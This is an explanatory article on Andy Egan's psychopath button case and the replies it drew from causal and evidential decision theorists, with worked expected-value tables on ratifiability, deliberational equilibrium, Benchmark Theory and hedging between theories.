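# Egan's Psychopath Button and Causal Decision Theory

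## What is the psychopath button, and how is it meant to refute causal decision theory?

The psychopath button is a thought experiment in decision theory, the philosophical study of what makes a choice rational. Paul is deciding whether to press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them. But he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would far rather live in a world with psychopaths than die. Should he press it?

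The philosopher Andy Egan published this question in 2007 in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, in the *Philosophical Review*. The paper dates in draft from 2005, and in it Egan credits David Braddon-Mitchell with suggesting the case. Egan thinks Paul clearly should not press the button, and reports that nearly everyone agrees. But causal decision theory (CDT) seems to recommend pressing it. CDT is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best results, holding fixed one's beliefs about what one cannot affect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, it is the prevailing view among theorists who distinguish it from its main rival.

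### The two theories

Evidential decision theory (EDT), the rival to causal decision theory, is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, judged by expected value conditional on doing it. The two theories usually agree because, as the philosopher James Joyce (2009) points out, an act is typically a sign of some outcome only to the extent that it helps to cause or prevent it.

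EDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Taking only the opaque box is therefore strong evidence that it holds $1 million, so EDT favours taking one box. CDT favours taking both, because the money is already there or it isn't, and in either case taking both brings $1,000 more.

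Many people agree with EDT about the boxes. The Smoking Lesion, a medical case with the same structure but no predictor, is a harder problem for EDT. Susan would like to smoke. She knows that smoking is correlated with lung cancer, but only because a condition tends to cause both. Among people with the condition, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Smoking would be bad news for Susan because it would suggest that she has the condition, but it would not harm her. Egan, like most causal decision theorists, thinks she should smoke, whereas EDT implies that she should not.

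Egan states the difference between the theories in terms that come from David Lewis. A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does. Let *K* stand for such a hypothesis and *A* for an act. Let *c* be the agent's credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and *v* the value the agent puts on an outcome. Both theories work out how good *A* would be under each *K*, weight the answers by credences, and add them up:

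EDT value of *A* = Σ *c*(*K* | *A*) × *v*(*K* & *A*)

CDT value of *A* = Σ *c*(*K*) × *v*(*K* & *A*)

EDT and CDT differ only in the weights they use. EDT weights each hypothesis by the agent's credence in it conditional on her doing *A*, so the weights can change from one act to the next. CDT uses her unconditional credence, so the weights are the same for every act. Under each hypothesis about Susan's health, smoking is a little better than not smoking, so with constant weights CDT must rank smoking higher. EDT gives the cancer hypotheses more weight when it evaluates smoking than when it evaluates abstaining, and this outweighs the pleasure of a cigarette.

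### Paul's choice in numbers

Egan works out figures for a companion case and leaves Paul's case to the reader, so these figures are illustrative. Not pressing the button changes nothing and is worth 0. Pressing it is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −90 if he is.

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

The columns correspond to two dependency hypotheses. Pressing the button would kill the psychopaths under both, but it would kill Paul only under the first. He cannot now change which hypothesis is true, because pressing the button does not turn anyone into a psychopath.

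Suppose Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05 overall, 0.95 conditional on pressing the button, and 0.02 conditional on refraining. His overall credence has to be the average of the two conditional credences, weighted by the probability he gives each act, so he must think he has about a 3% chance of pressing.

CDT uses Paul's overall credence that he is a psychopath. On that credence, the expected value of pressing is 0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10 = 5, which is higher than the 0 for not pressing, so Paul should press. EDT uses his credence conditional on pressing, which gives 0.95 × (−90) + 0.05 × 10 = −85, so he should not press.

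CDT's verdict depends on how likely Paul thinks it is that he is a psychopath. Egan's description gives Paul's opinion of people who press such buttons but does not spell out his opinion of himself. With these payoffs, CDT favours pressing only if Paul's overall credence that he is a psychopath is below 0.10. If it is higher, both theories advise him not to press. In his retelling of the case, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz states explicitly that the person at the button is highly confident of not being a psychopath.

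### The argument against CDT

Egan's reasoning takes only a few steps.

1. When someone faces two options, it is irrational to choose the one they confidently expect to cause the worse outcome.
2. If Paul presses, he chooses an option of that kind.
3. CDT endorses pressing.
4. The correct theory of rational choice endorses no irrational acts.

It follows that CDT is not the correct theory. The argument has the same form as the one causal decision theorists had long used against EDT, with the button in place of the Smoking Lesion. Critics of EDT, including Lewis, had also objected that it recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news", or seeking good signs rather than good results. Egan replies that CDT, more generally, also recommends an irrational policy, that of performing acts one confidently expects to do harm.

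Egan grants in a footnote that the opening premise has exceptions. A long shot can be worth taking if the prize is large enough, even when the most likely result is a loss. Paul's gamble is not one of these exceptions, because given that he presses, he has a 95% chance of losing 90 and a 5% chance of gaining 10.

The second premise matters more, because "expects" has two readings. Before deciding, Paul is 95% sure that he is not a psychopath, and so 95% sure that pressing would do good. He expects harm only when he supposes that he actually presses. Egan's argument depends on the second reading. A defender of CDT could insist on the first, accepting that nobody should do what they expect to turn out worse but denying that Paul would be doing so.

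*Problems for Decision Theories* (2008), a blog post about Egan's paper, describes an awkward consequence of that defence. An agent who follows CDT presses the button, belatedly takes account of having pressed it, and now expects to die, though neither the button nor the agent's psychology has changed. The agent knew all along that pressing would be strong evidence of psychopathy, but gave that knowledge no weight when choosing. Egan takes this to show that CDT, as Lewis formulated it, fails to capture its own slogan, which is to do whatever one expects to bring about the best results. Lewis's formula ranks acts by their expected results given the agent's initial beliefs about what causes what. This ranking usually agrees with the slogan, but not in Paul's case.

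### Why the cure for the Smoking Lesion does harm here

Holding credences fixed gives Susan the right advice but fails Paul. *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains why by starting with a standard counterexample to EDT, in which something causes both an act and a bad outcome, and altering it so that the same thing causes the act and also makes the act harmful. In the altered version, a rare gene inclines people to smoke and makes smokers, but nobody else, vulnerable to cancer. A decision to smoke now suggests that smoking will be dangerous. CDT ignores that evidence, as it did before, and recommends smoking even though it will probably make Susan ill.

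CDT therefore ignores a different kind of evidence in each case. In the original Smoking Lesion, Susan's choice would be evidence only about how well off she already is, which smoking cannot change, so she loses nothing by ignoring it. Paul's choice would be evidence about what pressing the button would do to him, and he has to answer that causal question before he can tell which act has the better results.

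In *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, Harold Noonan observes that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem can justify their choice simply by saying that they get more money than they otherwise would, no matter what the predictor did. Paul can't give a similar reason for pressing the button, because pressing is better than refraining if he is sane but much worse if he is a psychopath. Whether he should press therefore depends on how likely each of these is. Noonan illustrates the point with another of Egan's cases, Newcomb's Firebomb. In this case the million dollars is certainly in the opaque box, but if the predictor foresaw the agent taking both boxes, there is also a bomb that will burn the money when the agent does so. Taking both boxes is then no longer sure to gain the agent an extra $1,000, and will almost certainly destroy the million.

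The recipe works only if the gene is rare, as the LessWrong post concedes, because CDT would also advise against the act if the agent already thought the gene was common. This condition corresponds to the 0.10 threshold in Paul's case. *Problems for Decision Theories* notes that the choice must also give the agent evidence that introspection could not. If Paul could find out by introspection whether he was a psychopath, pressing the button would add no further evidence. Susan's case against EDT likewise needs an act that reveals more than she already knows about her own desires, so an opponent who objects to Egan's stories on this ground will find it hard to keep the Smoking Lesion. The LessWrong post holds that a fully general decision theory should cover people who cannot see all of their own motives.

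### Egan's other cases

Egan assigns values to the outcomes in a companion case, the Murder Lesion. Mary is considering whether to shoot Alfred. If she shoots and hits, things will go very well for her (10). If she shoots and misses, Alfred will find out and things will go very badly for her (−10). Not shooting is worth 0. Mary has practised, her gun is reliable and Alfred is a large, slow target, so she thinks she would very likely hit. She also knows of a brain lesion that makes people more likely to attempt murder and more likely to miss when they shoot. Most people who shoot have the lesion, and most of them miss.

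Mary would gain as much from a hit as she would lose from a miss, so CDT favours shooting whenever her unconditional credence that she would hit is above one half. If that credence were 0.8, for example, shooting would have a value of 6. But if she does shoot, she probably has the lesion and will probably miss. If her credence in a hit, conditional on shooting, were 0.2, the value would be −6. Egan holds that shooting is irrational for Mary in the same way that pressing the button is irrational for Paul.

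People disagree more about Mary, and Egan admits that some do not find it clearly irrational for her to shoot. This may be partly because she risks no more than she stands to gain, whereas Paul risks his life for a moderate improvement in the world. Joyce (2012) sets the worst outcome at −30 in his analysis of the Murder Lesion, which makes the two cases more alike. Egan's argument needs only one successful counterexample, and the psychopath button is the one that nearly everybody accepts.

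Egan adds some cases in which the agent has news about the future or the past. A time traveller wants to save a document lost in the fire at the library of Alexandria, and could either smuggle it out beforehand or try to prevent the fire. If history cannot change, any attempt to prevent the fire will fail, yet a capable traveller who has not settled on a plan may be confident that such an attempt would succeed. In another case, an infallible oracle tells someone that a rabid dog will bite them. They should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes rather than poison the neighbours' dogs. In both cases, according to Egan, CDT can endorse the doomed plan because it leaves out the agent's knowledge that the plan will fail. The oracle need not be infallible, but trying to escape its prediction becomes a worse idea as its reliability increases.

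Egan thinks the new cases refute CDT, but he also rejects EDT, because he accepts the Smoking Lesion as a fatal objection to it. In the 2005 draft, he regrets having no third theory to offer. Later writers have treated the result as a dilemma. *Egan and Agents*, for instance, tries to escape it by repairing EDT. It proposes that when a test shows that an agent's conditional credences would mislead her, she should replace them with fictitious ones that are equal to each other.

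### No act that Paul can stand by

Whether the options in the case are ratifiable matters for almost everything philosophers have since written about it. An act is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as every alternative on the supposition that one has decided on it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to improve EDT, and Paul Weirich and William Harper later adapted it to CDT. To test an act, one supposes that the agent has decided on it, adjusts the agent's credences to fit, and uses those credences to value all the options. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable and taking one box is not, because two boxes contain $1,000 more than one whatever the agent has decided.

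Neither of Paul's options passes.

| Paul supposes that he has decided to | Credence that he is a psychopath | Value of pressing | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.95 | −85 | 0 |
| Refrain | 0.02 | 8 | 0 |

If Paul supposes that he will press, he concludes that he is almost certainly a psychopath and should not press. If he supposes that he will refrain, he becomes even more confident that he is not a psychopath, so pressing looks safe and worthwhile. The −85 matches EDT's value for pressing because both calculations assume that Paul presses. For refraining, EDT assumes that Paul refrains and compares the resulting value with −85. The ratifiability test instead compares pressing with refraining on the assumption that he has decided to refrain, and pressing comes out better by 8.

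Paul therefore faces an unstable decision problem, one in which leaning towards any option gives the agent evidence that another is better. Philosophers have discussed such problems since at least 1978, when Allan Gibbard and William Harper described the best-known one, Death in Damascus. A man in Damascus knows that Death is due to meet him at midnight. He can spend the night there or in Aleppo, and he will survive if he is not where Death looks for him. Death is good at predicting where people will be, so once the man settles on either city, he has reason to think that Death will look for him there and that the other city is safer. He has a ratifiable option only if he can toss a coin that Death can't predict and let it decide.

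Brad Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) treats the Psychopath Button and the Murder Lesion as examples of the same phenomenon. Joyce likewise sees Egan's cases as asymmetric versions of Death in Damascus. The asymmetry gives them their force. The man in Damascus is in equal danger in both cities, so when CDT fails to settle where he should go, it is hard to say what better advice he could have had. Paul, however, will have to think he is probably about to die if he presses, whereas if he refrains, the worst he can think is that he probably missed a gain. Refraining seems clearly right, even though it is no more ratifiable than pressing, but CDT applied to his initial credences recommends pressing.

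The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a milder conclusion than Egan does. It takes the cases to count against calculating every act's value from the same fixed information, but not against versions of CDT that include a ratifiability test, because that test takes account of the evidence an act provides. In Paul's case, however, neither pressing the button nor refraining passes the test. The encyclopedia acknowledges that what a causal decision theorist should recommend when no option passes is an open problem.

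## Does causal decision theory really tell Paul to press?

Egan calculates expected value using the credences Paul has before he starts thinking about the button, and treats the result as CDT's final advice. Joyce replied in 2012 that this misapplies the theory. He accepts that pressing has the higher expected value on those credences, but denies that Paul should act on them yet.

### Paul's leanings as evidence

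An expected value is only as reliable as the credences used to calculate it. Paul should therefore learn what he can about what pressing would cause before he decides, provided that learning it has no downside. Joyce treats this as a requirement on any proper use of CDT. Paul's own deliberation gives him such evidence. Once he concludes that pressing looks better, he has reason to expect that he will press. Because he believes that nearly everyone who presses is a psychopath, he must then raise his credence that he is one, which makes pressing look worse than it did.

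Paul's initial beliefs also fit together badly. He calculates that pressing is better, yet gives himself only about a 3% chance of doing it. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, explains that Joyce finds this inconsistent because a rational agent should believe that he maximises expected value, and Paul believes that he probably won't. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, similarly argues that if pressing were rational and Paul knew that he was rational, he would know that he was going to press, and then he could hardly be confident that he was not a psychopath.

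Joyce models the rest of Paul's deliberation using a method from Brian Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). Paul works out the value of each act and raises his credence that he will perform the better one. He then adjusts his credence that he is a psychopath to match, and repeats the process until his credences stop changing.

Let *p* be the chance Paul gives himself of pressing. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 if he presses and 0.02 if he refrains, so overall it is

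0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) = 0.02 + 0.93*p*

On the same payoffs as before, the value of pressing is

−90(0.02 + 0.93*p*) + 10(0.98 − 0.93*p*) = 8 − 93*p*

Refraining is worth 0 throughout.

| Chance of pressing | Credence that he is a psychopath | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% (where Paul starts) | 0.05 | 5 |
| 6% | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| 8.6% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.21 | −10.6 |
| 100% | 0.95 | −85 |

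Pressing looks better to Paul when *p* is below 8.6%, so he leans further towards it, and refraining looks better when *p* is above 8.6%, so he leans back. He settles at about an 8.6% chance of pressing, where his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.1 and both acts are worth 0. This is a deliberational equilibrium, meaning that further reflection on his own leanings no longer changes how he values the options. In Schwarz's version, all and only psychopaths press, so Paul's credence that he will press equals his credence that he is a psychopath, and the equilibrium chance of pressing is exactly 10%.

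Paul has to change his mind gradually to reach this equilibrium. If he became certain that he would do whatever currently looked better, he would switch between the two acts forever. Joyce finds a similar equilibrium in the Murder Lesion, where Mary's credence that she has the lesion rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and shooting ends up no better than not shooting.

### What Paul may do at equilibrium

On Joyce's account, CDT permits Paul either to press or to refrain, because the two acts are tied. Neither act is ratifiable, so he will regret whichever he chooses, but Joyce does not count this regret against the choice. Paul has acted rationally if he did what was best, or tied for best, once he had used all the evidence he could freely get.

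Frank Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, sets a stricter requirement, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. Paul can foresee regretting either act, so Arntzenius allows mixed decisions, which assign a probability to each act instead of selecting one. Paul should decide to press with a probability of about 9%, which matches his equilibrium credence. Making that decision tells him nothing new, so he has no reason to revise it. In the published version, *No regrets* (2008), Arntzenius presents this as a new decision theory, having found both CDT and EDT unsatisfactory.

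Plommer argues that Paul would regret the mixed decision too. Arntzenius takes its value to be the average of the values of pressing and refraining, which at equilibrium is 0. That would be correct if the outcome of Paul's internal lottery were unrelated to his psychology. But Paul believes that people who end up pressing are nearly always psychopaths, however they came to press. On the figures above, the mixed decision gives him about an 8.2% chance of being a psychopath who presses and a 0.4% chance of pressing safely. It is worth about −7.3, whereas either act chosen outright is worth 0.

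Plommer compares this to a bet on two pets. An animal shelter has tossed a coin to decide whether to send someone two cats or two dogs, named Tom and Tim in either case. Betting that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is betting that he is a dog. But a rule that makes the person bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat, and on "cat" if Tom is a dog, guarantees a loss. If Paul could randomise in a way unrelated to psychopathy, the objection would fail, but pressing would then no longer be evidence that he is a psychopath, so the case would differ from Egan's.

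Plommer concludes that no option, mixed or pure, is free of regret, and that rationality therefore can't require Paul to find one that is. This supports Joyce's view over Arntzenius's, with the correction that Paul should choose one act outright. A practical difficulty remains, because Paul will still want to change his mind as soon as he expects to go through with either act.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects to the equilibrium itself, asking how Paul can be 90% confident that he will refrain if he finds the two acts equally good. Ahmed suspects that such a person has stopped acting as an agent and is merely predicting himself. Schwarz replies that someone choosing between two equally good things can settle on one and be confident of taking it while remaining indifferent. Schwarz also suggests that people may have less control than usual in unstable problems. They can reason their way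 to the right state of indecision, but a process below the level of reasoning then determines what they do.

### Is pressing merely optional?

Most people who hear about the button think that Paul must not press it, but Joyce's account implies only that he need not. Joyce doubts the intuition is reliable and suggests it may come from how Egan frames the case and from people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. William MacAskill, who explains the intuition differently, has objected to Joyce's reply.

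In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt thinks that people stop one step into Paul's deliberation. They notice that deciding to press would be evidence of psychopathy and conclude that he should refrain, without noticing that deciding to refrain would be evidence that pressing is safe. This explains why pressing looks bad, but not why people are so content to stop at refraining. That probably has more to do with the asymmetry between Paul's two possible mistakes.

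Armendt's own defence of CDT, which he calls the Simple Response, does not require Paul to reach equilibrium. Under CDT, the rational act at each moment is whatever is best on the agent's current beliefs. Pressing is rational when Paul starts, refraining is rational once he expects to press, and either act is rational if he reaches equilibrium. According to Armendt, Egan takes advice that was right for Paul's initial beliefs and faults it for being wrong after those beliefs have changed. Deliberation takes time and effort, so it can be rational to stop before equilibrium. This view implies that if Paul has to act at once on his initial beliefs, pressing is rational, which is the verdict Egan finds absurd.

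Some of the resistance to pressing may come from the numbers. Many readers would put the loss of Paul's life at far more than nine times the benefit of a world without psychopaths. If dying were worth −990 instead of −90, pressing would be worthwhile only if his credence that he is a psychopath were below 0.01. Even conditional on refraining, that credence is 0.02, so refraining would be stable and CDT would recommend it outright. The problem would remain unstable at these stakes only if refraining made Paul more than 99% certain that he was not a psychopath. With a perfect correlation, for example, his chance of pressing in equilibrium would be 1%.

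Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that people who want Paul to refrain are responding to risk. CDT as Egan presents it is neutral about risk. Lara Buchak's alternative starts from an act's worst outcome and adds the possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. A risk-averse agent might use the square of the probability as the weight. Solomon values dying at −1,000 and a world without psychopaths at 100, and gives Paul a credence of 0.95 that he is not a psychopath. Ordinary CDT values pressing at 45. With the risk weighting, its value is −1000 + 1100 × 0.95² = −7.25, so Paul should refrain, and this argument does not depend on what pressing would reveal about him.

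The result depends on the payoffs. With −90 and 10, the same weighting still puts pressing very slightly ahead, at 0.25. Solomon accepts that a risk-averse agent should sometimes press, since a theory that never allowed any risk of death for the sake of a benefit would be absurd. Whether a rational person can be averse to risk in value itself, as opposed to money, is also controversial. Solomon takes no side, and argues that the case doesn't threaten CDT either way. If such risk aversion is rational, a causal decision theorist can adopt it and let Paul refrain, and if it isn't, the intuition against pressing may be another result of a familiar mistake.

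In *Intentions and instability*, Bales (2018) tries to show that a follower of CDT will always refrain. Bales replaces the psychopaths with murderous androids. Lil is 99% confident that she is human. She can press a button that deactivates all androids, but only an android would be likely to press it. Suppose Lil chooses between intentions rather than acts. CDT first favours intending to press, which is worth 4 to her. But once she has formed that intention, she is 99% confident that she is an android. Keeping the intention is then worth −94, so she switches to intending to refrain.

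She is then confident again that she is human, so Bales has to explain why she doesn't switch back. He proposes, as a rule of thumb, that rational people reconsider an intention when much more seems to be at stake than when they formed it, and leave it alone when much less does. Lil formed the intention to refrain when she thought her life was in danger. Now much less is at stake, only getting rid of the androids, so she keeps it. If she foresees all this, she won't intend to press in the first place, because she would only have the trouble of changing her mind.

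This rule, not CDT, makes Lil refrain. If she applied CDT to her new beliefs, she would go back to intending to press. Bales answers that people reconsider their intentions out of habit, and that CDT evaluates choices, not habits. He acknowledges that this defence does not work for anyone who thinks CDT should also govern habits of reconsideration.

### Must anyone who takes both boxes also press?

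Ahmed disagrees with Egan. *Smokers and psychos* (2010) argues that if Newcomb's problem and cases like it do not already refute CDT, Egan's cases do not either. *Push the Button* (2012) concludes that CDT is right and the common intuition about Paul is wrong. In the argument, Ahmed adds a button B to Egan's original button, A. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it is not evidence of psychopathy, and it carries a small fee, which Schwarz sets at 1.

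| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press A | −90 | 10 |
| Press B | −91 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that Paul can only press B or do nothing. If his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, pressing B is worth 4. Pressing it would tell him nothing about himself, so everyone can agree that he should. Now suppose that he must press either A or B. Pressing A would be bad news, but it leaves him better off by 1 than pressing B, whether or not he is a psychopath. This is the structure of Newcomb's problem, so anyone who would take both boxes there should press A here. In Egan's case, Paul chooses between pressing A and doing nothing. If A is better than B, and B is better than doing nothing, then A must be better than doing nothing. A person who takes both boxes but refuses to press A must therefore give up the transitivity of preference, which Ahmed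 considers untenable.

Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A depends on what else Paul can do. If he must press one of the buttons, CDT favours A, so he will expect to press A and conclude that he is a psychopath. On Schwarz's assumption of a perfect correlation, pressing A is then worth −90, though pressing B would be worse. If he is free to press neither button, he settles at a 10% chance of pressing A, and pressing A is then worth 0. Ahmed's comparisons therefore rest on different beliefs that Paul would have about whether he is a psychopath, so they cannot be combined into a single ranking.

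On Schwarz's numbers, the chain breaks at the comparison between B and doing nothing if Paul has all three options. He settles at a 90% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of pressing A. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 0.1, so B is worth −1, which is less than doing nothing, although B was better than doing nothing when A was not available. This doesn't violate transitivity, because the three options still have a consistent ranking on any one set of beliefs. But the reply works only if Paul's beliefs change as he deliberates. A causal decision theorist who evaluates every choice using the same initial credences has no answer to Ahmed and should accept that Paul ought to press.

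Noonan agrees with Ahmed that if taking both boxes is rational, so is pressing, but draws the opposite conclusion. Noonan argues that pressing is not rational, so taking both boxes is not rational either. In Noonan's version of the argument, Paul considers all the options together. He should prefer the button with the fee to doing nothing, and Egan's button to the one with the fee. Removing the button with the fee, an inferior option, cannot then make Egan's button a worse choice than doing nothing.

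Noonan anticipates something close to Schwarz's reply. In the corresponding version of Newcomb's Firebomb, an agent who is convinced that he will take the option the predictor punishes must think that leaving the extra money alone would be better than taking the smaller sum. Noonan insists that the agent still has his original reason for preferring the smaller sum. But that reason was his confidence that taking it would not set off the bomb, and he has lost that confidence. Unless Noonan can explain why the agent should keep reasoning from a belief he no longer holds, a person can take both boxes and still refuse to press the button.

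## If pressing is a mistake, what explains why?

Egan wanted a theory on which Susan may smoke and Paul should not press. EDT gives only the second verdict, and CDT, even on Joyce's account, gives only the first. Several philosophers have tried to develop theories that give both.

### Ratifiable acts first, then EDT

Egan considers lexical ratificationism, on which an agent should choose a ratifiable act if there is one and follow EDT otherwise. On this theory, Susan should smoke, because smoking is ratifiable for her and abstaining is not. Paul has no ratifiable act, so he should follow EDT and not press the button.

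Egan rejects lexical ratificationism because of a three-option case he takes from Anil Gupta. Someone can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Most people who choose cigars have a medical condition that would make cigarettes better for them and not smoking very harmful. Most people who choose cigarettes have a condition that would make cigars better for them, and not smoking would harm them too. Non-smokers do best by not smoking. Not smoking is then the only ratifiable option, so the theory requires it. But a person torn between cigars and cigarettes seems to have good reason to rule it out.

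*Problems for Decision Theories* defends lexical ratificationism against this case. By stipulation, only a final decision is evidence of a person's condition, and an earlier leaning is not. So anyone whom the theory persuades not to smoke has strong evidence that not smoking suits them. Egan replied that a decision theory should also tell us when to criticise other people. It would be bizarre to tell a cigar smoker that he should have given up tobacco when doing so would probably have made him ill. The blog post accepts this and concludes that nobody else can advise the smoker until he has chosen. The defence is uncomfortable even when applied to the smoker's own deliberation, because not smoking cannot give anyone a healthier constitution, and choosing it for what it would indicate about one's constitution looks a lot like managing the news.

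Johan Gustafsson revised ratificationism in 2011 so that it would give the intuitive verdict in Gupta's case as well as in Susan's and Paul's. His version relies on a more complicated condition, "iterated general ratifiability". MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, grants that it gives the right verdicts for Susan and Paul, but finds it inelegant and sees no independent reason to accept the condition. Lexical ratificationism has a similar weakness, because it doesn't explain why we should follow EDT when no option is ratifiable, given that EDT gives the wrong verdict in Susan's case.

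### Measuring each act against a benchmark

Ralph Wedgwood's Benchmark Theory combines EDT and CDT in a more principled way. It uses credences conditional on the act, as EDT does, but follows CDT in considering only how the options compare under each dependency hypothesis, not how good or bad it would be for that hypothesis to be true.

In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood supports the use of conditional credences with an analogy to belief. Someone may have excellent evidence that it is raining and that they don't believe it is raining. They still can't rationally believe both, because doing so would make the second belief false. Whether they should believe a proposition depends on how probable it would be if they believed it, and Wedgwood thinks the same holds for choices. The other half of the theory comes from Gandalf's remark to Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings* that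 people do not decide what times they live in, only what to do with the time they have. An agent can't choose which dependency hypothesis is true, so it makes no sense to prefer an act because the act is evidence that a favorable one is true.

Let *b*(*K*) be the benchmark for hypothesis *K*, which is the average value of the available options if *K* is true. The score of an act *A* is then

Σ *c*(*K* | *A*) × (*v*(*K* & *A*) − *b*(*K*))

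In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes yields $500 more than the benchmark whatever the predictor did, and taking one box yields $500 less, so the theory favours taking both. Susan should smoke for the same reason. Paul's benchmark is −45 if he is a psychopath and 5 if he is not.

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −45 | +5 | −42.5 |
| Refrain | +45 | −5 | −4 |

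The scores use the same conditional credences as before, 0.95 for pressing and 0.02 for refraining. Both acts fall short of the benchmark, since neither is ratifiable, but pressing falls much further short. Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* puts the underlying idea in terms of regret. An agent who will regret either choice should make the one they will regret less. Unlike Joyce's equilibrium, this rule captures the asymmetry between Paul's two possible mistakes.

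The Benchmark Theory has a problem when Paul is given a third option. Schwarz, in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, adds an act X that is worth −210 if Paul is a psychopath and −10 if he is not, and that gives no evidence about whether he is one. X is worse than both pressing and refraining under either hypothesis, so adding it should make no difference. But it lowers the benchmarks to −100 and 0. Pressing now scores 10 and refraining scores 2, so according to the theory, Paul should press.

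Wedgwood foresaw this kind of difficulty, because people always have terrible options that they never think about. He therefore leaves out of the average any option that the agent is virtually certain not to choose, and any option that is dominated, meaning that another is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under some. X is dominated, so it drops out. Schwarz reports a reply that Briggs makes in *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes* (2010). Suppose there is one more possible state, with a negligible probability, in which X would be the best of the three acts. X is then no longer dominated, and Paul need not be certain that he won't choose it. The extra state is too improbable to affect the scores noticeably, so under the theory Paul should again press, and his reason is still that a dreadful alternative is available.

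Briggs also treats each option as both a voter and a candidate. An option "votes" for whichever act would look best on the supposition that the agent had chosen that option. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and Briggs derives a similar result for decision rules. This doesn't trouble Wedgwood, who sees no reason why a decision-maker must follow even a unanimous vote. In his theory, all that counts is how good each option looks on the supposition that it is chosen. But one of Schwarz's cases makes unanimity hard to dismiss. Someone can press a red button, a green button or neither, and is confident that a twin in another room will do the same. Pressing neither pays $60 for certain and green never pays more than $55, yet green scores highest on Wedgwood's formula. He can avoid this verdict only by excluding green in advance as a dominated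 option, which amounts to overruling his own formula.

Benchmark Theory offers a way out of Ahmed's two-button argument. When the options are compared in pairs, Egan's button beats the button with the fee, the button with the fee beats doing nothing, and doing nothing beats Egan's button. Wedgwood constructs a similar circle with three boxes of money and accepts it because he thinks a ranking applies only to the set of options the agent faces. That view is reasonable for serious options, but it doesn't help with X, which nobody would seriously consider.

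### Hedging between EDT and CDT

MacAskill's own explanation of Paul's case does not revise EDT or CDT. Philosophers have disagreed about the two theories for decades, so a reasonable person should not be certain of either. MacAskill proposes treating this decision-theoretic uncertainty like any other uncertainty. An agent should evaluate each act by each theory, weight the results by their credence in the theories, and add them up. An act then does well if a theory that strongly favours it has even a modest chance of being right.

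Robert Nozick had the basic idea in the 1990s, when he noticed that changing the prizes in Newcomb's problem changes people's opinions about it. In MacAskill's version, the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million dying children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Taking both boxes to get the gum seems mad. Now suppose the transparent box holds such a wish, and the opaque box holds either an identical wish plus the gum or nothing. Leaving the visible wish behind seems just as mad. EDT recommends taking one box in both cases and CDT recommends taking two, but the choice matters far more in the first case according to EDT, and far more in the second according to CDT.

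Nozick concluded that both theories are partly right and that the weights measure the legitimate force of each. MacAskill thinks uncertainty explains the same reactions with fewer assumptions, since it accounts for where the weights come from. He also considers someone who faces both pairs of boxes together. The safe choice is to take one box from the gum pair and both from the other. This is a small mistake according to both EDT and CDT, but it avoids a disastrous one according to either.

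In Paul's case, refraining is better than pressing by 85 according to EDT, and pressing is better by 5 according to CDT. If his credence in EDT is *p*, he should refrain when 85*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 5.6%. So he should refrain even if he is 94% sure that CDT is correct, provided that a unit of value means the same thing in both theories.

If people hedge in this way, their opinions about Susan and Paul should reverse when the stakes do. MacAskill finds that his do. In his altered Smoking Lesion, the lesion causes people to smoke before they turn 35 and to burst into flames on their 35th birthday, dying after hours of agony. Smoking does not contribute to this. Susan turns 35 tomorrow and has a slight whim to smoke. MacAskill thinks she clearly should not, although according to CDT she should.

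In the altered Psychopath Button, set in 1890, Paul knows that the infant Hitler is one of exactly two psychopaths, and he knows what Hitler will do if he lives. Paul is terminally ill with a few hours left, and only mildly prefers having those hours to killing Hitler. MacAskill thinks Paul should press. This reversal is weaker evidence than the one about smoking, because readers may be judging the case by their own values instead of Paul's. Most readers care far more about preventing Hitler's crimes than about a few hours of Paul's life. By those values even EDT favours pressing, since the button kills Hitler whether or not Paul is the other psychopath.

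MacAskill considers the objection that people merely can't imagine being certain that smoking is harmless, or that the predictor has no trick for changing the boxes. He answers that he would give the same verdicts if ten thousand children's lives were at stake instead of the stick of gum, and those are too many lives to sacrifice over a faint doubt about the story.

### How large are the stakes?

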